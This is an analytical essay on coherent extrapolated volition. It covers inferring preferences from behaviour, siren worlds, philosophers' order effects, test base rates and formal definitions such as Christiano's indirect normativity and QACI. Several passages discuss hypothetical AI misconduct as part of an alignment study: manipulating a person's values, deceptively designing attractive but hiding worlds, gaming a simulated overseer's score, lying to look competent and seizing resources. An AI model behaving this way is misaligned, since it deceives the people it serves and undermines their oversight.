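Cederborg's wording suggests a solution. Ana's wish to keep the book from Ben is about Ben, and Ben's wish that Ana read it is about Ana. If each can strike out the other's wish, they no longer share a preference for Ana reading it, and the machine gives the book to Ben. The same power would let the daughter in Yudkowsky's example strike out her father's wish to cut her, but it would also let a murderer strike out everybody's wish to lock him up. Someone still has to decide which preferences a person may strike out.

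## Recognising a member

Suppose a machine predicts that Ana, after centuries of study and thought, would want most of the world's farmland returned to forest, which she doesn't want today. To check the prediction, someone would have to compare it with what she would conclude, but she hasn't done the thinking. By contrast, anyone can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, or a proposed maximal lottery by computing one margin for each option, because the inputs are available. If someone could reliably carry out Ana's reflection, its result would be the answer, and nobody would need to test candidates.

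People therefore have to rely on substitutes. They can study what Ana does now, show her the candidate and see whether she approves, or ask people who are unusually good at moral reasoning.

### What behaviour leaves open

AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people want from what they do. A program is given a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how good the action is. Researchers usually assume that the person chooses well apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a program could learn without assuming in advance which mistakes people make.

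In their model, Ana's policy *π* describes what she would do in every situation. Her reward function *R* represents what she wants, on a scale from −1 to 1. Her planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her reasoning, biases and weaknesses. A planner and reward function together fit her if *p*(*R*) = *π*. The model assumes that the program knows *π* perfectly, so watching her for longer can't help.

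Say Ana buys fruit when she shops but takes a second dessert at parties. At least five pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her actual policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, including the dessert |
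| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |
| Chooses well in shops and badly at parties | Higher for healthier food | She wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation |
| Chooses badly in shops and well at parties | Higher for unhealthier food | She wants to ruin her health but loses her nerve in shops |

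Most people would choose the fourth explanation, but all five predict the same behaviour. Every reward function fits that behaviour, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and reproduces *π*.

A machine that acts on the wrong reward function can do great harm. Using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose it must choose between two options, one worth 1 to Ana and the other −1, and doesn't know which is which. Picking the wrong one gives the worst possible loss, which is 2. Tossing a coin gives an average value of 0, a loss of 1.

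Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a description of any pair that fits into a program for *π*, so no such description can be much shorter than the shortest program for *π*. But a few extra lines also turn a program for *π* into a description of any of the first three pairs in the table. If the shortest program for Ana's policy has a million lines and each conversion adds at most 20, every pair that fits needs at least 999,980 lines, while those three need at most 1,000,020. They are therefore among the simplest explanations of her behaviour.

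The fifth pair reverses both parts of the fourth, which takes little more than two minus signs in a program. So a preference for simplicity can barely distinguish Ana's true values, whatever they are, from their exact opposite.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design one in which the right pair is very short and all the others are very long, but they would have to know the right pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the three crude ones, partly because it would have to state the exact size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a simplicity test still isn't safe, because the result about opposite values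 doesn't depend on it.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting running time as well as length leaves the crude explanations about as good as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated rules out those three explanations, but not one that divides Ana's life into two kinds of situation and uses a different crude explanation for each.

People nevertheless judge what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions. Asking Ana what she wants doesn't remove the need for them, because her answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them means assuming that she is answering honestly and knows what she wants. The assumptions also vary. For example, people disagree about the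 rational answer to some well-known puzzles about risk, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

Looking inside a person's mind might help identify what they want. In one example, a poker player, Alice, calls Bob's bet with a hand that only one pair of cards in his hand could beat. She might want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he holds those cards. Either motive explains the call, though they are exact opposites. Someone who could read her decision procedure might see whether she was calculating the odds or judging Bob's confidence. Yudkowsky's machine uses the same kind of evidence when it finds that Fred invented his reason for killing Steve. But the processes in a brain aren't labelled, and deciding which represent wants and which represent errors takes further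 assumptions.

### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers the problem without any practical limits. He imagines a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited computing power. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

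Christiano thinks the difficulty is modelling mistakes. A machine that only has to match a human expert can copy the expert, and a more accurate copy is always better. To do better than the expert, it must discard the expert's mistakes, and even a perfect copy doesn't identify which parts of the behaviour those are. In a narrow task such as driving somewhere, it may be enough to treat mistakes as random noise around good choices. Christiano doubts that this would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that the brain has a neat purpose that could be used to define mistakes. A principled account of what the brain optimises would most likely give something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values.

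This applies to extrapolated volition, because idealisation consists largely of removing mistakes. Looking up what Ana would say after years of study in Christiano's table doesn't avoid the problem, because the table has her answers after every course of reading that fits in a human life, including years of propaganda. Someone has to decide which answers come from reflection and which come from damage. Ana's later self can't settle this, because in both cases she may be sure that she has learned something.

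### Approval that the candidate produces

If people can't infer Ana's volition from her behaviour, they could show her a candidate and ask whether she approves. But she may approve only because the candidate has changed her. The 2013 test, which requires approval before, during and after an act, has the same weakness.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of manipulative advertising, which gets people to buy something and leads a naive system to conclude that they like it. Ana's policy includes how she responds to manipulation, so her purchase is consistent both with liking the product and with having been tricked. A machine that isn't sure which explanation is right may have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose that leaving Ana alone gives her a life worth 0.90 by her present values. The machine could instead make her adore a tune that takes no effort to play, giving her a life worth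 0.898 by her present values and 1 by her new ones. If it assigns a 5 per cent chance to the new values being her real ones, it expects 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.898, or about 0.903, from altering her. It would therefore alter her, although it is 95 per cent sure that this makes her life worse.

A thought experiment from 2014 shows how the same thing can happen without any attempt to deceive. It begins with a hostile AI that can act only by proposing future worlds for people to inspect and, if they approve, bring about. The AI designs what is known as a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering. The world might look strange and a little wrong at first, but the longer people study it, the more they feel that they are discovering what they have always valued. A whole future is far too large to inspect completely, so the AI can hide the suffering where nobody will look.

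Even without the AI, the siren world is still one of the possible futures, and people who searched through all of them for the most attractive would eventually come across it. Real happiness may be easier to arrange than a convincing imitation, in which case good worlds should greatly outnumber siren worlds, but the most attractive world needn't be a typical one. People in a good world spend their time living rather than displaying their happiness to observers. A world designed entirely to impress observers can therefore look more attractive, even if nobody has hidden anything terrible in it.

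A longer search makes this worse. Suppose inspectors correctly rate every candidate between 0 and 10, except for one in a million that impresses them so much that they give it 20 whatever its quality. If they inspect a thousand candidates and choose the one with the highest rating, the chance that they choose one of these overrated candidates is about 0.1 per cent. If they inspect ten million just as carefully, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent.

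Extra checks help only if the misleading candidates fail them. If people add a summary, an automated test and a final interview, a thorough search will find the candidate that does best on all three. They could instead take the first acceptable candidate, but this works only if acceptable ones are common enough. One critic added that accepting a less attractive world doesn't make it better in the respects the inspectors overlooked, since nobody has selected for those either.

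Extrapolation carries a similar danger. If a machine chose the order of arguments that made Ana approve most warmly of the result, it would be searching for persuasion, as people do when they search for the most attractive world. Her approval at the end wouldn't show much either, since a fanatic's values also survive reflection. Whoever runs the extrapolation would have to choose the arguments without regard to where they lead.

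### Judges who change their minds

Some of this might matter less if the judges were experts, since professional philosophers know the standard moral puzzles and practise spotting irrelevant considerations. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether this expertise makes their judgements more consistent. Philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged the same moral cases in different orders, and the order affected all three groups about equally.

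Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tested expertise under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person read two cases in random order and rated the action in each from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. In the Switch case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one. The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

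People who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of neutral. People who saw it after Push or Drop gave it 4.2. The order also affected whether they thought that two actions were morally equivalent:

| Cases | Same rating when Switch came first | Same rating when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

These figures combine philosophers and non-philosophers, and the study found no significant difference in the size of the effect between the two groups. Among the 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share that gave both actions the same rating rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Switch came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42 to 52 per cent. The larger shift among the specialists could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they are steadier than the others. The effect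 was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases, or among those who said they already had a settled opinion.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

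The wording mattered even more than the order. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody. When the first problem of this kind that philosophers saw described how many people would be saved, 32 per cent chose the gamble. When it described how many would die, 79 per cent did. The wording had less effect on the second such problem they saw. This is evidence against the explanation that people reasonably took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better, because that reading should have affected both problems equally.

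The results for principles were less consistent. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted it if they had seen Switch first, and 46 per cent if they had seen Push first. In the later study, 59 per cent accepted it if they had seen Switch first and 62 per cent if they had seen Switch second, so the effect on principles didn't reappear. Too few philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones to settle the matter.

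Some judgements seem steadier than others. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) argues that order affects only judgements of actions that people normally find acceptable. That fits the large shift for Switch. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later study, the rating of Push, which people generally condemn, also shifted, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, so the claim is probably too strong. A membership test might still be more trustworthy when it relies on firm condemnations than on permissions.

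Later experiments have again found order effects among philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, recount that some experimental philosophers consider intuitive judgements about such cases altogether unreliable. The results don't require so strong a conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves still suspect that a high enough level of expertise would protect people, and they wouldn't expect the philosophers best known for writing about these cases to change their verdicts when the order changes. CEV also supposes far more reflection than fifteen seconds, or even a career in ethics, allows. But the experiments studied present people, who would have to run the test.

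If many judges saw the cases in random order, with half seeing each order, about 35 per cent would rate Push and Switch the same. A second large group would produce nearly the same figure. But a repeatable figure doesn't establish whether the two actions are equivalent, or what the judges would think after a thousand years.

### Rare members and an imperfect test

Even a much better test could be useless if members are rare. Suppose it passes every member and only 1 in 1,000 non-members. If a fraction *b* of the candidates are members and the test passes a fraction *f* of the non-members, the share of passing candidates that are members is

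*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If members are rare, most candidates that pass a test can be non-members, even when the test passes every member and only one non-member in 1,000. If one in a million of a billion candidates is a member, the test passes all 1,000 members and about a million non-members, so a candidate that passes is a member only about 0.1 per cent of the time. If one in ten of 10,000 candidates is a member, the same test passes 1,000 members and 9 non-members, so a candidate that passes is a member about 99 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure when members are one in a million, the test could pass only about one non-member in 100 million.

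Human judges are far less reliable than this. The shift from 24 to 45 per cent in the Push and Switch cases implies that at least about a fifth of the participants would have answered differently if the cases had come in the other order. If a test wrongly passed a fifth of non-members, only about 36 per cent of the candidates that passed would be members, even if one candidate in ten were a member.

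Combining tests could help a great deal. Two independent tests that each pass 1 in 1,000 non-members would together pass only one non-member in a million. Even if members are also one in a million, about half of the candidates that pass would be members. A third such test would raise the share to 99.9 per cent. But judges with the same weaknesses aren't independent. If one non-member in 10,000 is attractive enough to fool every judge, adding more judges can never raise the share above about 1 per cent.

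The calculation also assumes that the candidates are a random sample. If a machine has already searched for candidates that people like, people will wrongly accept a larger share of the non-members.

Nobody knows the true error rate of a test for recognising a member. Doctors can measure how often a blood test is wrong by comparing its results with later diagnoses, but nobody has a collection of confirmed members to check a CEV test against. Some non-members are easy to recognise, such as wishes inferred from a potted plant's movements, but correctly rejecting a thousand examples like that shows little about how the test performs on plausible candidates.

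### Conditions that people can check now

Nobody can confirm that a candidate is a member, but some candidates can be ruled out. Fred's wish for box A fails because the diamond is in box B, and finding that out doesn't require simulating centuries of reflection. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that any process claiming to compute CEV must be factually accurate and competent, because CEV assumes better knowledge and faster thinking. Accuracy and competence can both be checked today against facts that don't depend on anyone's approval.

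One can test a machine's accuracy by asking it for the probabilities of future events and comparing them with what happens. A suitable score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the machine estimates a 70 per cent chance of rain and reports 0.7, its expected score by its own estimate is 0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected score is 0.25. It therefore gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate, and flattering the scorer doesn't help. To test competence, Kazeev and Phan propose measuring results chosen in advance, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers, because people tend to reward advice that agrees with them.

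The same idea could apply to reflection over short periods. A machine could make a sealed prediction of what Ana will think about farmland after a month of reading and discussion, and someone could compare it with what she says at the end. If the machine usually got these predictions wrong, nobody should trust its account of her views after a thousand years. Success would be weaker evidence because, as with the polarising map, differences that hardly show at first can lead to opposite extremes. A machine could correctly predict her views for every month that anyone had time to check and still be wrong about where her reflection ends.

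Kazeev and Phan also want AI developers to insist on honesty and respect for the rule of law, whatever people turn out to prefer. These are less useful as tests of membership. They acknowledge that an idealised humanity might approve of some well-meant deceptions, so a candidate that includes one could still be a member. Honesty matters more in the machine that reports the result. A system judged only by outcomes could learn to lie whenever lying works, for example by overstating the benefits of a treatment so that patients keep taking it. It would then do well on the test of competence, but people would have a reason to doubt everything else it told them about their volition.

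These checks are worth making because they could remove most bad candidates with little effort. If one candidate in a million is a member and the checks eliminate 99.9 per cent of non-members, about one in a thousand of the remaining candidates is a member. About half of the candidates that pass the test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would then be members, compared with 0.1 per cent without the checks. This assumes that the non-members that survive the checks are no more likely than the others to pass the test.

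But facts don't settle the questions for which people most need an extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan accept that no outside benchmark shows whether to favour economic growth or conservation, or the individual or the group. Even judging competence requires first choosing a goal. One could judge advice about education by the pupil's later earnings, by her independence or by how well her society holds together, and these standards may favour different advice. Kazeev and Phan would leave such choices to users and to the variety of human values, which is reasonable for an assistant but doesn't identify humanity's volition.

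Better forecasting can't identify Ana's values either. The explanation that she wants to be healthy and the explanation that she wants to ruin her health predict exactly the same purchases. They would score the same on every forecast of what she does, but a machine that acted on the second would try to make her ill.

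## Definitions that leave the search to the machine

The main reply to the 2013 remark is that people needn't find a member of the set themselves if they can define one precisely enough for a machine to look for it. Mathematicians often define numbers that they can't compute. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Exactly one whole number fits this description, but nobody could write it down because it has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. One can define a goal the same way, as whatever some process would produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity.

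People may find it easier to agree on such a definition than on the answer it gives. Arbital imagines two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise. They could still agree on an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, since each expects the evidence to support his own figure. People who disagree about humanity's volition could similarly agree on how a machine should work it out, though they may stop agreeing once they see the answer.

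### A first definition that replaces itself

Yudkowsky gave the first version of this reply in 2004. The programmers write what he calls an initial dynamic, a first procedure for extrapolating volitions, and use it to work out what procedure people would want instead. The first procedure has to be satisfactory but doesn't have to be the best. He compares it to an AI that is just clever enough to improve its own code. The programmers could test and adjust the procedure for years before it rewrote itself.

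But he also warns that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The initial dynamic must be well defined in an engineering sense and work well enough to answer extremely complex questions. It takes in models of people's minds and whatever else the AI knows, and it outputs a piece of code that humanity wants to run. The 2004 paper describes the step between input and output only as "something complicated", so nobody can yet say whether the output is computable.

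The choice of a first procedure may also decide the last one. Suppose that after reflection 80 per cent of people would want the machine to act on simple majorities, and the other 20 per cent would want it to require 90 per cent agreement. If the first procedure requires 90 per cent agreement, that rule stays, because only 80 per cent want to change it, but if the first procedure acts on simple majorities, that rule stays instead. Yudkowsky allows that different satisfactory definitions might lead to different self-consistent ones in this way, or might all lead to similar ones. He suggests that the machine could survey the possible starting points and endpoints to see whether one obviously stands out. If none does, the machine needs a standard for comparing them, and it would have to take that standard from the procedure it started with.

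### One person with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply the missing step. His definition has two inputs. *H* is a mathematical model of one person's brain, defined as the result of searching all possible models for one that explains a set of brain scans. *T* is a mathematical description of a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The process is what would happen if the person could use that computer for as long as they liked. They could create comfortable surroundings and other people to work with, and simulate whole worlds. At the end they return a number, *U*, and the AI's goal is to make *U* as high as possible.

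An AI can affect the result of a fixed calculation because the person in the calculation can simulate the world that contains the AI, see what the AI does there, and return a high number only if they approve. An AI that understands this has a reason to do what the person would approve of. In the LessWrong discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one commenter compared the arrangement to a trade. The people in the imaginary world can't act in ours, but they can influence what the AI does here because they control the number, which is all it cares about.

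The definition may have no output. If the person accidentally starts a program that runs forever, they never return a number. One could stop any program after, say, a million years of running time, but Christiano wants the person to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations. A commenter suggested giving the imaginary computer an extra instruction that reports whether a program will ever stop. No real computer could have an instruction that does this for all programs, but that isn't a problem in a definition nobody intends to run. The instruction wouldn't help with another commenter's worry that somebody with unlimited power to please themselves might put off the work forever.

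Christiano doesn't think his definition is an adequate solution, and he wouldn't want anyone to run an AI with it. He claims only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. Because the definition is precise, critics can say exactly what they object to.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano has formalised how to hand the work over safely but not how to do it. It proposes instead to work out from neuroscience how people make decisions, idealise that procedure by its own criteria, and give the result to an AI. The objection describes Christiano's definition accurately, but he omits the method deliberately, because a definition doesn't have to include a way of finding what it defines, just as a definition of the number of primes doesn't have to include a method of counting them.

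A more damaging criticism is that the definition might pick out the wrong thing. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that people are less charitable and think less clearly when they are hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But knowing what hunger is like may also be part of why people care about others who suffer. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include hunger, and the decision could change what the simulated person concludes after centuries of thought. The choices of whose brain to use and how long to let them think could also change the conclusion. Each set of choices gives a precise definition, but the mathematics doesn't show which one should guide an AI.

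### Preferences in a world of cells

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) starts from a physical world rather than from a person. The world is a collection of cells, each in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines the next state of all the cells from the present one. Nothing in it is labelled as a person or a preference, and the same is true of our world if everything in it, including brains, obeys the laws of physics. The definition therefore has to specify which arrangements of cells want something, and what they want.

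Its inputs are a complete history of the world and two kinds of probability. *P*(*u*) is how plausible a goal *u* is before one looks at the cells, with simple goals more plausible than complicated ones. *P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent pursuing *u* would choose to put the arrangement *s* there. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that *s* has the goal *u*:

*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*)

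Suppose an arrangement either has the goal of keeping the cells around it full, with prior probability 0.2, or is indifferent to everything, with prior probability 0.8. An agent with the goal would choose this arrangement with probability 0.05, and an indifferent one with probability 0.001. The probability that the arrangement has the goal is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0008), or about 93 per cent. If many other arrangements kept the cells full equally well, the 0.05 would be smaller, and so would the probability that this arrangement has the goal.

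An arrangement's welfare is the average of how well the history satisfies each possible goal, weighted by these probabilities. The output is the sum of the welfare of every arrangement at every moment, which gives a single number for the whole history. Oesterheld calls the result "incomputable in theory and practice". No algorithm can compute exactly how simple every goal is on the measure he suggests. The sums are also enormous, because a hundred cells contain about 10³⁰ different groups at each moment, and each group counts as an arrangement that might have a goal.

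The total may also be infinite if a history never ends. If welfare is always 2 in one history and always 1 in another, both totals are infinite, although the first history is plainly better. Oesterheld adds up the differences between the two histories instead, which settles this case but may not settle others. When welfare goes up and down, the result can depend on the order in which one adds the terms.

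This is not a definition of CEV, because it doesn't idealise preferences and it counts those of every arrangement of cells, not only people's. But it shows how much a definition has to specify when it can't identify people by pointing at them. Oesterheld also mentions a difficulty that applies to every proposal of this kind. Trivial arrangements with trivial goals might be so numerous that they dominate the total, which would make the definition a bad one. This is hard to check because nobody can compute the total.

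### Finding people and files in a model of the world

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is closer to CEV. Its inputs are a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of the people in it, and unlimited computing power. It first matches each brain with the decision procedure it carries out, preferring procedures that fit the brain's causal structure, describe its behaviour briefly and portray the person as reasonable. It then derives the values the person's more rational self would hold, and translates the person's concepts into the events in the world they refer to. The output is a goal for the AI that combines everyone's values.

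Ku wrote the definition as program code and challenged critics to point to any function in it that nobody knows how to compute. This is an unusually strong claim for a definition of this kind, but it means only that the output is computable in principle, since nobody has the complete model or the unlimited computer needed to compute it. The translation step can also fail to give an answer. If there are no souls, for example, it might fail for someone who has devoted her life to saving them.

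A participant in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's design because it assumes less about what morality is. They doubted that people have fundamental norms definite enough to determine their moral views, since those views seem to depend heavily on people's surroundings and on what earns them status. Some people may gain status in their circles by refusing to reconsider their views, and a procedure that reads their norms off their brains might then return a wish never to reflect further. Christiano's definition leaves such questions to the person with the computer, so it avoids building in a wrong answer, though that person may still reach one.

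Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), identifies a person by means of a computer file. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. Someone actually receives a file containing a question, thinks for a while, and saves an answer in a second file. The counterfactual is what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question. An answer can include a further question for another run of the same interval. By passing notes from one run to the next, the person could in effect think for far longer than one interval, and the plan is for the final answer to determine what the AI should pursue. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* presents this as a way of implementing CEV or a long period of reflection.

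The inputs are the two files and a list of possible worlds, each a mathematical object with a weight. To use them, the definition has to locate the files inside each world. This is hard because, with enough freedom to choose the rule for recognizing a file, one can find any file anywhere. Suppose the question file consists of the digits 1011. Wherever the model of the world contains 0110, a rule that flips the first, second and fourth digits turns it into the question file.

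Preferring simple rules largely solves this part of the problem. If the file consists of a million random digits, a rule that finds it in the wrong place needs about a million digits of instructions for flipping. Stating where the real file is should take far fewer. If every extra digit halves a rule's weight, the false locations have almost no influence. Simplicity helps more here than it did with Ana's wants, which it could barely distinguish from their opposites, because a long random file is much more distinctive than a want.

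Real copies cause more trouble. The file may also be in a backup, whose location might take no more digits to describe than the original's. If the question is replaced only in the backup, the person at the desk still reads the old question and gives the old answer. If the two locations had equal weight, half the weight would go to a case in which nobody reads the new question. The definition therefore has to pick out the copy that the person reads, which brings back some of the difficulty of describing a person.

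QACI isn't computable either. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* bases its measure of simplicity on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can calculate that length in every case.

### Acting on an answer nobody has computed

A machine can know something about a quantity without computing it. Roughly one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is prime, and we can estimate how many primes there are to within a tiny fraction of a per cent. No known method could determine whether that count is odd or even, so we can only give each possibility a probability of one half. Christiano hopes that *U* is like this. If the AI can carry out any reasoning that we can, it can be nearly certain that *U* would be low if the AI tortured people, even if it can only guess what *U* implies about farmland.

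Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the rule for acting on such guesses. The utility of a world is how good someone would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI should take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the defined process would favour forest over farmland, and a 30 per cent chance that it would favour farmland. The process would score the results of three possible actions as follows:

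| Action | Score if it favours forest (0.7) | Score if it favours farmland (0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn nearly all farmland into forest | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Farm all the land that can be farmed | 10 | 100 | 37 |
| Replant a third and keep the rest easy to convert | 85 | 80 | 83.5 |

The third action has the highest expected score, although it isn't the best under either outcome. The AI should turn nearly all the farmland into forest only if it is more than about 84 per cent sure that the process would favour forest. Its caution comes from the scores, not from an instruction to be cautious or keep options open, and with different scores the same calculation could lead it to gamble.

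The calculation also requires the two columns to use the same scale. If the scores in the second column were ten times as large, farming all the land would have an expected score of 307, compared with 299.5 for the mixed plan and 70 for the forest. Christiano's definition avoids this problem because the process returns a single number, and the AI is uncertain only about its value. If the process instead returned a ranking or a verbal description of a good world, someone would have to choose the scale separately.

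But a precise definition can fail to provide the 0.7 and 0.3, as a commenter in *Formalizing value extrapolation* showed. We could replace the brain scans in Christiano's definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the scans but nobody can feasibly turn back into them. We could then add an instruction to try every possible set of scans until one matches the code. If the code is long enough to rule out accidental matches, the new definition picks out the same brain, process and number. We would still expect the number to be low if the AI tortured people, because we know that the code came from a person. To an AI given only the definition, the code would be a meaningless string of digits.

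Christiano replied that the AI could use people's own models of one another, or ask them. The commenter wondered what it would ask, and how anyone could answer, when nobody knows how to define torture formally. That point was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because language models trained on human writing can describe torture and what people think of it in some detail without a formal definition. They would still have to recognise that the string of digits is connected to people. So even with a precise definition, the AI needs ordinary evidence about human beings to make the estimate, and it has to work out how that evidence bears on the definition.

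Christiano came to share some of this concern. He worried that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions. In a later version, he defines utility through the answers of people living in the real world under the AI's protection, who can pass the question on to their slightly later selves. Those people should be much easier for an AI to predict. But a critic pointed out that the chain might lead to people in a future that the AI considers very unlikely, and the AI may never have needed to predict anything about such a future.

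### Pursuing the definition faithfully

In the farmland example, an AI that knew the process's verdict could choose an action that scores 100, whatever the verdict was. An AI that doesn't know the verdict therefore expects to gain 16.5 points by finding out, so it has a reason to spend resources on this. Some commenters feared that an AI with Christiano's goal would turn everything it could reach into computers to work out the verdict, and would learn only afterwards that people had wanted to keep the Earth. One commenter replied that an AI that could see it should take over the world would also see that it should do so without destroying anything.

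The reply works if the AI has good estimates early on. An AI that is nearly certain that *U* would be low if it destroyed the Earth will count that as a drawback of searching, but an AI that has only the string of digits will not. So starting with a vague but usable understanding of what people want may matter more for safety than the precision of the final definition.

The AI might also influence its own definition. The person inside the calculation may simulate the AI to see what it does, and the AI could choose its behaviour so that the person returns a high number for the wrong reasons. A commenter suggested that the process should take no input from the AI, but a person who never looks at what the AI does can't reward it for doing well. The compromise was to let the people inside study the AI only once they understood how to do so safely, which leaves them to judge when it is safe. The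 people inside might also put their own interests first and have the AI serve them rather than the people outside the calculation.

Even an AI with exactly the right goal can pursue it badly. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that anyone who can't say in theory what the best decision is probably isn't ready to build something that approximates it. This supports one part of the case for indirect definitions, that an ideal is worth defining even if nobody can run it. But they also point out that calculating expected utility requires an account of what would happen if the AI took each action, including those it won't take, and they consider the existing accounts unsatisfactory.

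One of their examples is an AI that trades shares and sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He will demand $100 million only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the AI will pay, or if there is one and he predicts that it won't. He explains all this in the demand. An AI that treats its own actions as evidence reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it will lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An AI that pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one with the same goals that refuses loses only $0.6 million.

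Blackmail may be a particular problem for indirect definitions. The post *An argument against indirect normativity* reports that Christiano took one such objection seriously, but it omits the details because LessWrong restricted discussion of the topic. A commenter replied that blackmail threatens many kinds of AI, with or without indirectly defined goals. Some designers would leave this problem to the process too. In the rough sketch of QACI, the AI makes a single decision, which can be to run itself again with different inputs, and the person in the interval works out which decision theory to use. The AI still needs a way to choose its first action before it has the person's advice.

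The machine also needs to have the definition as its goal. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, which Leake published as carado (2023), divides the project into writing a formal goal and designing an AI that takes any formal goal as input and pursues it. Developers instead shape the behaviour of today's language models with examples and feedback, and the finished model has no place to insert a formula. A language model could read the definition of QACI and explain it well without having any tendency to act on it.

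### Another layer of indirection

A critic of CEV on LessWrong thinks that all such proposals follow a pattern. When designers reach a question that they aren't wise enough to answer, they arrange for a wiser person or a cleverer machine to answer it. But the arrangement always depends on some new question that the designers have to answer themselves. The critic gives four examples:

- A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the whole Earth and a better planner would clean more floors, but it wouldn't become wiser. What is it about people that lets them do so?
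- An AI could act on what an extrapolated person would dream, instead of what she would want. Hardly anyone would choose this, but designers should be able to say why wants are the right thing to use.
- A table of which words tend to follow which in someone's tweets contains too little of him to extrapolate. How detailed does a model have to be?
- Designers who believed in astrology might build it into the simulated world where an extrapolated person lives. She could live there for thousands of years and come out certain that the planets govern people's lives.

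The second question seems the easiest, because people already treat their considered wants, not their dreams, as reasons to act. The fourth is harder, because the designers would see nothing wrong with the result. Testing the machine's forecasts against real events would expose a belief in astrology but not a mistaken assumption about what matters.

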